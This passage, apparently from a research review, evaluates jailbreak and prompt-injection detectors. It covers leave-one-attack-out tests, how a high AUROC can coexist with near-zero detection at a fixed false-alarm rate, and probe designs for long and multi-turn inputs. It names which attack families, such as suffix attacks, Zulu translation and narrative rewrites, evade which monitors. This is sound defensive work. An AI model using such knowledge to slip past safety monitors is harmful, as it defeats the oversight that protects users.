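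When Fomin removed both datasets of plain harmful requests from training, the probe caught fewer than half of such requests. This result is partly excusable, because a company that wanted to block these requests would include examples in training, and nobody would knowingly deploy a detector trained without them. Still, the remaining training data included jailbreaks, many of which contain harmful requests, so the probe had some relevant examples to learn from. If it had learned to recognise harmful content inside a jailbreak, it should have done better when the same content appeared without one.

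A fairer test for many companies would keep the kind of harm in training and leave out the attack technique. Sharma and colleagues did something close to this. They generated training examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, then tested the classifiers on held-out attacks that combined a forbidden topic from training with unfamiliar techniques. This resembles the position of a company that knows which information it wants to protect but doesn't know how people will ask for it. Such a test wouldn't measure whether the detector could recognise a kind of harm the company had forgotten to list.

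A held-out set may also use a different definition of an attack. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, the training attacks included plain harmful requests and prompt injections, with AdvBench probably supplying most of them. The detector had to recognise harmful requests on HarmBench and Alpaca, but on Qualifire it had to recognise attempts to override instructions, whether or not the result would be harmful. This change of task may explain some of the difference between a detector's scores on these sets.

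The disagreement is most serious when the two definitions give the same prompt different labels, as can happen with BIPIA's harmless planted instructions. If 40% of the attacks in a left-out dataset are harmless, a detector that perfectly flags only harmful instructions will catch 60% of the attacks. Collecting more varied training data under the same definition wouldn't raise that figure. A researcher could check for mismatched labels by having people relabel a sample of the left-out prompts according to the training definition, without seeing the detector's scores.

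Leave-one-out tests also measure only a detector's first encounter with an attack. Once someone identifies a new family, the developer can collect examples and retrain the detector. Qian and colleagues suggest treating their alarms as a signal to add the new source to the known ones, but they didn't test whether this restores protection. A detector with a poor leave-one-out score could still be useful if its developer notices new attacks quickly and can retrain the detector easily. How useful depends on how much harm can happen before retraining, which leave-one-out tests don't measure.

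### Failed folds and passed folds

If the labels agree and the test gives the detector a fair threshold, a failed fold shows that the detector missed a family of attacks it hadn't trained on. This is enough to refute the claim that it catches all new attacks, without any assumption about the population of future attacks.

A failed fold shows a weakness in the training procedure and the remaining data, not in the detector that a company deploys. That detector would normally be trained on all the known families, including the one that caused the failure, and may catch it easily. The failure is still a warning, because the deployed detector will also have no training examples of a family that nobody has yet collected. If repeated training runs give different results, as they did on port scans, that inconsistency is also a weakness.

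A passed fold is more limited evidence, and its value depends on how likely a poor detector is to pass. Suppose a detector with good general ability passes a fold 95% of the time. If a poor detector passes it 90% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that the detector is good by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If a poor detector passes it 10% of the time, a pass multiplies those odds by 9.5.

Zaro's DDoS fold is nearly uninformative by this standard, because all four detectors caught every attack in it, including the two that caught only about a quarter of left-out attacks on average. The DoS fold is more informative, because the tree-based detectors caught almost everything and the neural networks almost nothing. A researcher can estimate how informative a fold is by also running a few simple detectors on it, such as a word-frequency classifier. If they catch the left-out attacks too, the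 more complicated detector's success on that fold gives little reason to expect it to catch the next new attack.

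## Good ranking with poor detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

A detector can get a high AUROC on a left-out attack family and still miss every attack in it once deployed. AUROC measures how well the detector ranks attacks above benign prompts, but a deployed detector must use one threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports many such cases among detectors that use a language model's internal signals.

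### How AUROC can hide a complete miss

Let TPR(*u*) be the true-positive rate at the threshold where the false-positive rate is *u*. Then

AUROC = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> TPR(*u*) d*u*.

AUROC is the average detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. A company that tolerates a false-positive rate of at most 5% uses only a small part of that range. A detector that caught no attacks at rates up to 5% and every attack at higher rates would have an AUROC of 0.95. If the limit were 1%, a detector could have an AUROC of 0.99 and still catch no attacks within the limit.

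Suppose there are 100 benign prompts and every attack scores between the eighth and ninth highest of them. Each attack outscores 92 benign prompts, so the AUROC is 0.92. A threshold that flags five benign prompts catches no attacks, while one that flags eight can catch them all.

Researchers in other areas of security have raised the same problem. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) studied attacks meant to determine whether an example was in a model's training data. They argued for measuring the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less, and found that most earlier attacks did poorly by that standard.

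### Thresholds set on curated prompts

To limit false alarms to a share α, Tehabsim and colleagues compute the detector's scores *s*(*x*) on a set *C* of benign calibration prompts and set the threshold at

τ = *Q*<sub>1−α</sub>({*s*(*x*) : *x* ∈ *C*}),

where *Q*<sub>1−α</sub> is the quantile that a share 1 − α of the scores do not exceed. With 200 calibration prompts and α = 5%, about ten of them score above the threshold. Nothing in the formula keeps the rate at 5% on benign prompts from another source.

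The study covers five detectors, each on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B:

- MTK, the detector from *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tracks which reference prompts a new prompt most resembles as it passes through the model's layers.
- GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients, the changes it would cause to the model's parameters in training, with those of safe and unsafe examples.
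- HiddenDetect measures how closely the activations match a direction associated with refusals.
- A linear probe uses logistic regression on activations from one layer.
- Windowed perplexity, the baseline, looks only at how hard the text is to predict.

The first four are the internal detectors. MTK and the probe both use 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts. The malicious prompts come from collections of harmful requests and include none of the twelve attack families in the test. This is stricter than leaving out one family at a time, because these detectors have no jailbreak families to learn from.

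Tehabsim and colleagues set each threshold to give 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of everyday instructions. They then applied it to 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat, which real users had sent to a chatbot. The table shows the share flagged.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
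| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could explain a false-alarm rate of up to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 rates are higher. MTK had fewer false alarms when its threshold came from an equally small sample of ToxicChat prompts, so the main problem was the kind of calibration prompt, not the number. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations had false-alarm rates above 5%.

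For MTK and the probe, part of the explanation is that 300 of their benign reference prompts also come from Dolly. Dolly prompts resemble these reference prompts and get low scores, which lowers the threshold. This can't explain the results for perplexity, which uses no reference prompts. Real users' prompts may be less predictable than carefully written instructions.

Other detectors have the same problem. Biswas set ProtectAI's threshold for 1% false alarms on one benign collection, and the detector then flagged 39.7% of harmless e-mails and tables from BIPIA. *SALLIE* (2026) describes an activation-based detector whose threshold kept false positives at or below 0.1% on validation data, but one version had a false-positive rate of 6% on text. Dolly was one of the main sources of those false alarms, so prompts that are easy for one detector can be difficult for another. False-alarm rates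 can also vary with subject matter. Sharma and colleagues report that their classifiers flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in one academic test and 26.05% of those in a harder one.

Setting the threshold on ToxicChat prompts instead brought false alarms close to 5%, but it also reduced detection on the same prompts with the same scores. On Llama-2, the probe's mean detection rate over the twelve families fell from 95.4% to 70.5%. MTK detected 18 of 42 attacks from nanoGCG, a version of the GCG suffix attack, down from 39.

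### Detection by attack family

The table gives MTK's AUROC and detection rate for five of the twelve families, with the threshold set for 5% false alarms on ToxicChat. SAA (simple adaptive attacks) adds a fixed template and an optimised suffix to a harmful request. The Zulu family translates requests into Zulu, and DrAttack splits them into parts.

| Family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
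|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 0.942, 11.4% | 0.918, 0.2% | 0.981, 100% | 0.850, 2.6% |
| Zulu | 0.902, 3.4% | 0.975, 75.2% | 0.958, 68.8% | 0.866, 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 0.969, 93.6% | 0.984, 95.6% | 0.925, 10.8% | 0.961, 74.4% |
| DrAttack | 0.922, 58.4% | 0.960, 86.2% | 0.928, 12.4% | 0.957, 78.8% |
| PAIR | 0.936, 76.8% | 0.956, 82.8% | 0.977, 90.6% | 0.939, 72.6% |
| Mean of all twelve | 0.935, 57.0% | 0.962, 74.2% | 0.943, 60.8% | 0.912, 55.4% |

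On Llama-3, MTK caught one of 500 SAA attacks despite an AUROC of 0.918. If the scores of attacks and benign prompts had followed bell curves of equal width, MTK would have caught about 63% of the attacks with the same AUROC.

SAA on Llama-2 is close to the invented example with 100 benign prompts. MTK caught 11.4% of the attacks when it flagged 5.4% of the 500 benign prompts, and all of the attacks when it flagged 7.6%, or eleven more benign prompts. The released SAA prompts all contain the same harmful request and differ mainly in their suffixes, so they probably get similar scores, which makes a sudden jump unsurprising.

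To see whether the poor results were specific to that request, Tehabsim and colleagues built SAA prompts from 850 different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of these prompts on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna. Without the suffixes, it caught 93.5%, 96.9% and 6.7%. So on the two Llama models, the suffix got most of these prompts past the detector. The researchers had reused existing suffixes without optimising them for the new requests, so some of the prompts might not have worked as jailbreaks.

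The pattern extends beyond MTK and SAA. Of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a model, 11 had at least one attack family of 50 or more prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.85 and a detection rate below 20%. Nine still did when SAA was excluded, mostly because of Zulu.

With a limit of 1% instead of 5%, no internal detector's mean detection rate exceeded 41.6%. These are the results on Llama-3:

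| Detector | Mean AUROC | Caught, 1% limit | Caught, 5% limit | SAA, AUROC | SAA caught, 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 17.4% | 74.2% | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 20.0% | 64.6% | 0.832 | 0.8% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 1.2% | 8.5% | 0.090 | 0.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% | 0.586 | 0.0% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.595 | 16.0% | 23.3% | 1.000 | 100% |

MTK has the best mean AUROC and the best detection rate at 5% false alarms, but the probe catches more than twice as many attacks at 1%. On Llama-2, even perplexity caught more attacks than MTK at 1% false alarms (17.1% against 12.5%), although its mean AUROC was only 0.574, compared with MTK's 0.935. Perplexity ranks fluent attacks poorly but scores some suffix attacks above almost every benign prompt.

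### Ranking failures and threshold failures

HiddenDetect and MTK both missed nearly all SAA attacks on Llama-3, but for different reasons. HiddenDetect failed at ranking. Its AUROC of 0.090 means that a benign prompt outscored an attack in about 91% of pairs. Any threshold low enough to catch most of the attacks would also flag most benign prompts, so the detector would need a different score.

MTK's case is a threshold failure because it ranked most SAA attacks above most benign prompts but below the few benign prompts that set the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more of these attacks but cause more false alarms. If the owner can't tolerate the extra false alarms, the developer has to change the score so that the attacks rank above the highest-scoring benign prompts.

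A threshold can also be stricter than the owner intended. Biswas used a language model as a judge, with its threshold set for 1% false alarms on direct prompts. When instructions to change a model's behaviour were hidden in documents, the judge missed 80.5% of attacks and flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents. Biswas attributes the misses entirely to the threshold, because the AUROC was 0.909. A lower threshold would still have been within the 1% limit, but we can't tell from the AUROC how many more attacks it would have caught. The SAA results show that a detector can have an AUROC above 0.9 and still catch almost no attacks, even at a 5% false-alarm rate.

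Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a similar gap when predicting whether an AI agent would carry out an instruction planted in a tool's output. One activation probe had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 positive cases at a threshold set for 5% false alarms. Some of the gap is probably because Gao calculated the AUROC on single attempts, while each case combined up to ten attempts at the same task, and one alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm. Two other detectors in the same test, with thresholds set for 10% false alarms, had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%.

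Gao also found that AUROC and detection can move in opposite directions. In an experiment on predicting refusals, training a detector for false-positive rates below 10% lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold set for 10%, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. This result was exploratory, obtained after Gao had seen the test data. A version trained for 5% caught fewer attacks than the original detector.

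### Changing the reference examples

The choice of reference prompts can also determine which attacks a detector catches. MTK is a useful case because its score depends directly on them. At each layer, it does the following:

1. Find the *k* benign reference prompts whose activations are nearest to the new prompt's.
2. For the *j*-th nearest of these, count the malicious reference prompts that are nearer still. Call this number *m*<sub>j</sub>.
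3. Compute the average rank of the benign neighbours, *r* = (*k* + 1)/2 + (*m*<sub>1</sub> + … + *m*<sub>k</sub>)/*k*.

For example, if *k* is 3 and the counts are 0, 1 and 2, the benign neighbours rank first, third and fifth, and *r* is 3. If no malicious prompts were nearer than these neighbours, *r* would be 2. The values of *r* from all the layers form a trajectory. An isolation forest, an algorithm for finding outliers, scores how unusual this trajectory is compared with those of benign prompts. MTK therefore flags prompts with unusual trajectories, even if they are not the closest to known harmful requests.

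Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious reference prompts with SAA-style prompts that weren't in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful requests. Each time, they refitted the isolation forest and reset the threshold for 5% false alarms. The table gives the detection rate for SAA, followed by the mean for the other eleven families, averaged over three sets of reference prompts.

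| Reference prompts | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0%, 61.0% | 0.2%, 78.5% | 43.8%, 47.2% | 1.1%, 56.3% |
| 200 ordinary replacements | 0.0%, 55.5% | 0.2%, 78.9% | 35.7%, 41.7% | 0.9%, 55.9% |
| 200 SAA-style replacements | 70.6%, 56.4% | 100%, 72.7% | 32.4%, 9.5% | 100%, 49.2% |

On Llama-3, SAA detection rose from 0.2% to 100%, while mean detection of the other families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. The control had almost no effect, so the SAA-style prompts must have caused both changes. The pattern was the same on Vicuna. On Llama-2, detection of the other families fell about as much with ordinary replacements, so the SAA-style prompts probably didn't cause the drop. On Mistral, the SAA-style prompts didn't improve SAA detection and nearly eliminated detection of the other families.

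A developer who finds a poorly detected attack family in a leave-one-attack-out test will usually add that family to the training data. These results are a reason to repeat the test on all the other families afterwards. But they come from one unusual detector, and a probe that learns a boundary from labelled examples may respond differently.

Even the random choice of reference prompts from the same sources can decide the result. When the test prompts and the isolation forest were held fixed, MTK's detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which reference prompts were drawn. MTK's released code specifies a random seed for each model, and the main results above use those seeds. Compared with about 50 other runs, the released seed gave the second-best mean AUROC on Llama-2 and the best on the other three models. On Mistral, it produced the 100% detection of SAA in the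 table of families, but the median over 50 seeds was 30.3%. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about why the seeds were chosen, but figures from those seeds alone overstate MTK's performance.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose that a service receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks. With the best mean detection rate in the study, 41.6%, and a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector catches 416 attacks and flags 9,990 of the 999,000 benign prompts. Only 416 of the 10,406 flags are correct, or about 4%. In general, if a share π of prompts are attacks, the share of flags that are correct, called precision, is

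π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR).

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41.6% | 1% | 416 | 9,990 | 4.0% |
| 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9.1% |
| 41.6% | 0.4% | 416 | 3,996 | 9.4% |
| 41.6% | 0.05% | 416 | about 500 | about 45% |

Detecting every attack would improve precision about as much as cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.4%. The Llama-3 probe behind the 41.6% figure had a measured rate of 0.4%, although its threshold was set for 1%. It raised only two false alarms among 500 prompts, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.4%.

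Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, did the same calculation for a fine-tuned prompt-injection detector with an F1 above 0.98 on its own test set. Its precision was 89.3% with nine benign prompts per injection but 7.0% with 999. Axelsson made this base-rate argument for intrusion detection in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that researchers still have no clear idea what counts as a low false-alarm rate.

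How much low precision matters depends on what happens to flagged prompts. Refusing 9,990 harmless requests would annoy many users, but sending them to a more accurate classifier may be practical. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a first classifier that needs little compute passed about 10% of traffic to a second one. A later version with a probe as its first stage flagged 0.05% of production traffic overall. A second stage can remove false alarms, but it can't recover the 584 attacks that the first stage missed in the example. For a first-stage detector, the detection rate at a 10% false-positive rate may therefore be more useful than the rate at 1%.

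### Limits of the study

Tehabsim and colleagues tested published jailbreaks that don't adapt to the detector. SAA adapts only to the model it attacks. In the original MTK paper, an attack optimised against HiddenDetect cut the detector's detection rate to near zero, and 78% of the attempts on Llama-2 both jailbroke the model and escaped detection.

GradSafe's official version covers only Llama-2, so Tehabsim and colleagues adapted it for the other three models. They used an adapted version of HiddenDetect on all four. HiddenDetect's very low scores on Llama-3 may reflect the adaptation more than the method, and the researchers warn against treating their results as a ranking of detectors. The four language models date from 2023 and 2024 and have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Current models may represent these attacks differently, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how well a probe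 would work on a new model.

An automatic process labeled the WildChat prompts as benign, so some of the supposed false alarms could be real attacks, though removing prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak made little difference. A missed attack also doesn't necessarily produce a harmful answer. The researchers checked 40 answers that an automatic grader had classed as harmful, and only three met a stricter standard of practical harm.

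These limits cast more doubt on the size of the gap between AUROC and detection rate than on its existence. One family with an AUROC of 0.918 and a detection rate of 0.2% is enough to show that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a high detection rate.

### What to report for each left-out family

Leave-one-attack-out studies could measure this gap by adding a few steps to each fold:

1. Set the threshold for a stated false-alarm rate, such as 1%, on benign prompts from real users that played no part in training.
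2. Report the share of the left-out family that scores above the threshold.
3. Measure the false-positive rate on a separate set of real benign prompts, and give the number of false alarms as well as the percentage.
4. Report the AUROC on the same prompts, which helps to tell a ranking failure from a threshold failure.

To guarantee a limit on the false-alarm rate at 95% confidence, Gao's minimum is 59 independent benign calibration prompts for a limit of 5% and 299 for 1%. These numbers follow from the same calculation as the earlier bound for a perfect score. With only the minimum number, the threshold has to be the highest benign score, which may be too strict to catch many attacks. A larger sample allows a lower threshold with the same guarantee. The 200 Dolly prompts would be too few for a limit of 1%, and no number of Dolly prompts would guarantee the false-alarm rate on ToxicChat.

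Even a strict false-alarm limit would be misleading if it were set using benign prompts from the training sources. Shire and Kim's detector caught 98.4% of injections at a 1% false-positive rate on its own test set. At its default threshold, it flagged 31.4% of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. After further training on 419 harmless prompts that resemble attacks, its false-positive rate on similar hand-picked prompts fell from 48.1% to 0.1%, but its rate on the public prompts was still 31.0%. Both sets are deliberately difficult, so they test particular weaknesses and can't replace a sample of ordinary traffic.

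Reports should list the detection rate for each attack family alongside the mean. On Llama-3, MTK's mean detection rate across families was 74.2% at the 5% false-alarm limit, but it caught only one attack in 500 from one family.

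## How probes fare on long, multi-turn and real traffic

Leave-one-attack-out evaluation tests a detector on an attack method it wasn't trained on, but the test prompts are usually about as long as the training prompts and come from the same period. Real users paste in whole documents, build up a request over several messages, and copy jailbreaks that appeared after the detector was trained. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on very long inputs and on conversations. *JailbreaksOverTime* covers how detectors perform as jailbreaks change over ten months.

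### Training and test data in the Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyber-attacks. They tested the probes on nine sets of prompts, four harmless and five malicious. The validation data, which they used to choose the threshold and the best training run, covered only two of the nine kinds of prompts.

| Test set | Contents | Kind used in training | Kind used in validation |
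|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | harmless coding requests | yes | yes |
| Short security questions | harmless requests that resemble attacks | yes | no |
| Security conversations | several turns, never malicious | yes | no |
| Long code prompts | harmless, over 900,000 tokens on average | no | no |
| Short attacks | requests labelled by security experts | yes | yes |
| Malicious conversations | harmless at first, malicious later | yes | no |
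| Long attacks | a harmful request among whole code repositories | no | no |
| Existing jailbreaks | known techniques applied to the short attacks | no | no |
| Narrative rewrites | short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro turned into stories | no | no |

No prompt appears in more than one of the three splits. Even the kinds of prompt seen in training differ somewhat between splits. The ordinary training prompts include traffic from one Google product, while the validation and test prompts include traffic from another. The training data contains 1,928 short attacks but only 41 malicious conversations.

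### Combining scores over a million tokens

A probe can score every token, but it then needs a rule for combining these scores into one score for the prompt. The simplest rule is the mean. If *s*<sub>j</sub> is the score of token *j* and the prompt has *n* tokens, the mean is

(*s*<sub>1</sub> + … + *s*<sub>n</sub>)/*n*.

Suppose a prompt contains a harmful passage of *k* tokens that score *a* each, and the other tokens score −*c* each. The mean is then

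−*c* + (*k*/*n*)(*a* + *c*).

With *k* = 50, *a* = 4 and *c* = 1, the score is 1.5 for a prompt of 100 tokens, 0 for 250 tokens and −0.75 for 1,000. At 900,000 tokens it is −0.9997, almost the same as for a prompt with no harmful passage. A probe with a threshold of 0 would therefore miss a passage in a long prompt that it would catch in a short one.

An attention probe replaces the mean with a weighted average,

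Σ e<sup>*u*<sub>j</sub></sup>*s*<sub>j</sub> / Σ e<sup>*u*<sub>j</sub></sup>,

where the probe learns to give a higher *u*<sub>j</sub> to tokens that matter more. This delays the dilution but doesn't prevent it. If *u* is 5 points higher for the harmful tokens, each gets about 148 times the weight of an ordinary token. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the passage still gets only 0.8% of the total weight, and the score is −0.96.

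MultiMax, which David and colleagues also used, takes the highest score instead. It has several heads that each score tokens differently, and it adds up their maximum scores. With one head, the score in the example is 4 at any prompt length. But a long harmless prompt has more chances to contain a token with a misleadingly high score. If each ordinary token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, the false-positive rate would be 0.1% for prompts of 1,000 tokens and 59% for prompts of 900,000.

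As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues' main probe computes an attention-weighted average of the token scores in each window of ten consecutive tokens, then takes the highest average. With equal weights, one stray token scoring 4 among nine scoring −1 gives a window average of −0.5, which doesn't trigger an alarm. A window entirely inside the harmful passage still averages 4.

### Error rates on each kind of prompt

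The table gives false-positive rates for the four harmless sets and false-negative rates for the five malicious ones. Kramár and colleagues don't report error bars for individual sets, so the 95% intervals here are calculated from sample sizes inferred from the published percentages, such as 231 long attacks and 61 harmless conversations. Some of these sizes differ from those listed in the paper, and the sizes of two sets can't be inferred this way.

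| Test set | Mean | Attention | MultiMax | Windows | Interval for windows | Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.7% | not available | 0.3% |
| Short security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 4.7% | 6.7% | 3.7–11.9% | 14.1% |
| Security conversations | 8.2% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 5.7–21.8% | 19.7% |
| Long code prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 1.2% | 0.7–2.3% | 0.7% |
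| Short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 8.6% | 6.3–11.6% | 8.6% |
| Malicious conversations | 63.3% | 35.9% | 30.5% | 26.3% | 21.3–31.9% | 13.5% |
| Long attacks | 99.1% | 87.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 1.5–6.1% | 6.1% |
| Existing jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 5.2% | 2.4% | not available | 8.7% |
| Narrative rewrites | 47.6% | 43.4% | 44.8% | 42.5% | 37.9–47.2% | 20.7% |

The intervals cover only sampling error in the test set, not differences between training runs. They may also be too narrow if several test prompts contain the same harmful request.

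The results on long inputs closely match the arithmetic. The mean and attention probes missed most long attacks, while MultiMax caught nearly all of them but flagged 7.8% of the long harmless prompts. The window probe did well on both long attacks and long harmless prompts, even though it was trained without long prompts. The attention probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts and missed 88% of the long attacks, although the paper says attention probes flag too many long prompts.

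Training on long prompts worked about as well as changing the probe's design. An attention probe trained this way missed only 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, but training it took 22 times the resources. Both solutions have been shown to work only when a complete harmful request appears at the start of the prompt, at the end, or before the last repository. The tests don't cover harmful content spread thinly over a long document.

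Conversations remained difficult to classify. The window probe missed about a quarter of the malicious ones and flagged 7 of the 61 harmless ones. Flash missed fewer but flagged 12 harmless ones. A linear probe that takes the highest value of a running average over tokens missed only 5.4% of malicious conversations but flagged 46 harmless ones, so it barely distinguished the two. Training on more than the 41 malicious conversations used here might help, though the study didn't test this.

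Narrative rewrites were even harder to detect: the window probe missed 42.5% of them and Flash missed 20.7%. Neither the new designs nor the more varied training data greatly reduced the success of attackers who adapt to the detector.

### How close the probes came to prompted models

Kramár and colleagues combine the nine error rates into one figure, weighting false positives on ordinary traffic by 50, missed attacks by 5 and false positives on harmless security prompts by 2. The window probe's overall error was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Flash, 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.71% for the smaller Flash Lite. Kramár and colleagues state that another version of the window probe outperformed all the language models, but its error of 2.50% was higher than Flash's or Pro's.

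The ranking depends on the weights. When missed attacks had a weight of 1, the window probe's error was 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. But at the threshold chosen with those weights, the probe missed 39% of malicious conversations and 70% of narrative rewrites. The overall figures also don't match the published rates and weights, which give the window probe an error of about 4.2% instead of 2.64%, so the individual rates are a better basis for comparison.

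Even so, a probe came close to matching a prompted model that costs more than 10,000 times as much to run, and it made fewer errors on some kinds of prompt. The improvement over simpler probes also looks reliable. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times and kept the run with the lowest validation error. When they resampled these runs, the window probe beat the plain attention probe more than 99.6% of the time.

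The tests didn't establish which of the new designs was best. The window probe beat a design found by AlphaEvolve in only 51% of resamples. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. It had used some long prompts to score its candidates, so long inputs weren't entirely new to the design it found.

For many designs, the best of the 100 runs scored much higher on the test data than the run chosen using the validation data. This isn't surprising, since the validation data contains no conversations, long prompts or jailbreaks. Adding more kinds of prompt to the validation data might lead to a better choice, but those kinds could no longer be used to fairly test how a probe handles unfamiliar prompts.

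### Detectors trained on early jailbreaks

To study change over time, a researcher needs dated jailbreaks, and few collections have reliable dates. Piet and colleagues, who built the *JailbreaksOverTime* benchmark, therefore simulated most of the timeline from votes on JailbreakChat, a website where people shared jailbreak templates in 2023:

1. Collect 188 archived copies of the site and estimate each template's net votes on every day. There were 76 usable templates.
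2. Treat the day on which a template had the most net votes as its first appearance.
3. Draw ten jailbreaks for each day. Half the time, choose a template with probability proportional to its votes, as a newcomer might. The other half, use how fast it is gaining votes, to imitate people who follow the latest methods.
4. Insert a different harmful request into each jailbreak.

This produced 3,000 jailbreaks. Another 900 came from dated posts on sites such as Reddit and Discord, and 19,650 benign prompts came from WildChat conversations in the same ten months.

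Piet and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, to detect jailbreaks using the first month of data, then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Since 3,000 of the jailbreaks use only 76 templates, many later ones probably reused templates from the detector's training data.

The researchers tested a regularly retrained version on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attack methods absent from the benchmark. It caught 12% of the GCG attacks and 9% of the AutoDAN attacks. These unfamiliar attacks were much harder to detect than human-written jailbreaks that had changed gradually over ten months. The data end in 2023 and contain only single messages, so they can't show how fast attacks on current models change.

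### Retraining with and without human labels

Weekly retraining removed most of the decline. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector without retraining caught 95.8% (±2 percentage points) of jailbreaks over the whole period. Retraining on human labels raised this to 99.7%. Retraining on the detector's own predictions, which requires no human labelling, did equally well.

That second result depends on the initial detector being good. If it misses a jailbreak, the prompt enters the next training set labelled as benign, and the retrained detector learns to miss similar ones. When Piet and colleagues started with one week of human labels instead of a month and retrained monthly, the detector caught 95.6% of jailbreaks at a 0.3% false-positive rate, almost the same as the 95.5% it caught without retraining. With human labels throughout, it caught 99.8%.

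Smaller or partly frozen models also improved less from training on their own labels. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught at a 1% false-positive rate by models that started with a month of human labels.

| Detector | Never retrained | Weekly, human labels | Weekly, own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, all weights trained | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| TinyLlama, all weights trained | 93.5% | 99.7% | 94.6% |
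| Llama-3.2-3B, only a final classifier trained | 96.4% | 99.9% | 95.6% |

The last detector is the closest to an activation probe, because training leaves the language model unchanged. It did best of the three with human labels but got slightly worse with labels it generated itself. The smaller-model results come from single runs, so a difference of one point could be chance. The gain from human labels is larger, and the evidence is better for regular relabelling than for a probe updating itself.

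Piet and colleagues tested a slower method for finding attacks that a detector doesn't recognise. If the model's answer to a prompt is harmful, a second model separates the harmful request from the template around it. The system then puts ten other harmful requests into the template and flags the template if the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm. This method caught 59% of GCG attacks and 40% of AutoDAN attacks. It acts only after the model has given a harmful answer, so it is better suited to collecting new training examples than to blocking the first attack.

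### Prompted models and specialised detectors

A general language model might be more robust than a specialised detector because it can judge unfamiliar prompts without having been trained on a particular set of attacks. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested this in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* with a benchmark called BELLS. They asked six general models whether prompts were harmful and compared the answers with the output of five specialised detectors. All six models had better overall scores than any of the detectors.

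| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Plain harmful requests caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 86.8% ± 4.2 | 86.6% ± 6.8 | 1.5% ± 0.8 |
| DeepSeek V3, prompted | 60.5% ± 7.1 | 76.4% ± 11.0 | 0.7% ± 0.7 |
| NeMo | 79.5% ± 3.7 | 86.2% ± 7.2 | 18.9% ± 14.4 |
| Lakera | 77.8% ± 3.1 | 66.5% ± 9.2 | 10.1% ± 4.9 |
| LLM Guard | 79.9% ± 6.3 | 0.2% ± 0.3 | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard | 54.5% ± 5.9 | 4.9% ± 2.6 | 0.6% ± 0.7 |

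The published table swaps the headings of the first two columns. This appears to be a mistake, because the paper's breakdown by type of harm shows LLM Guard catching almost no plain requests.

Much of the gap comes from those plain requests, which LLM Guard and Prompt Guard weren't designed to catch. LLM Guard did better than DeepSeek V3 on jailbreaks alone. But Mariaccia and colleagues found that LLM Guard and Prompt Guard often flagged harmless requests written in a jailbreak format, so some of their success came from recognising the format. NeMo, the best of the five products, is a prompted version of GPT-3.5, so the comparison is partly between a newer general model and an older one.

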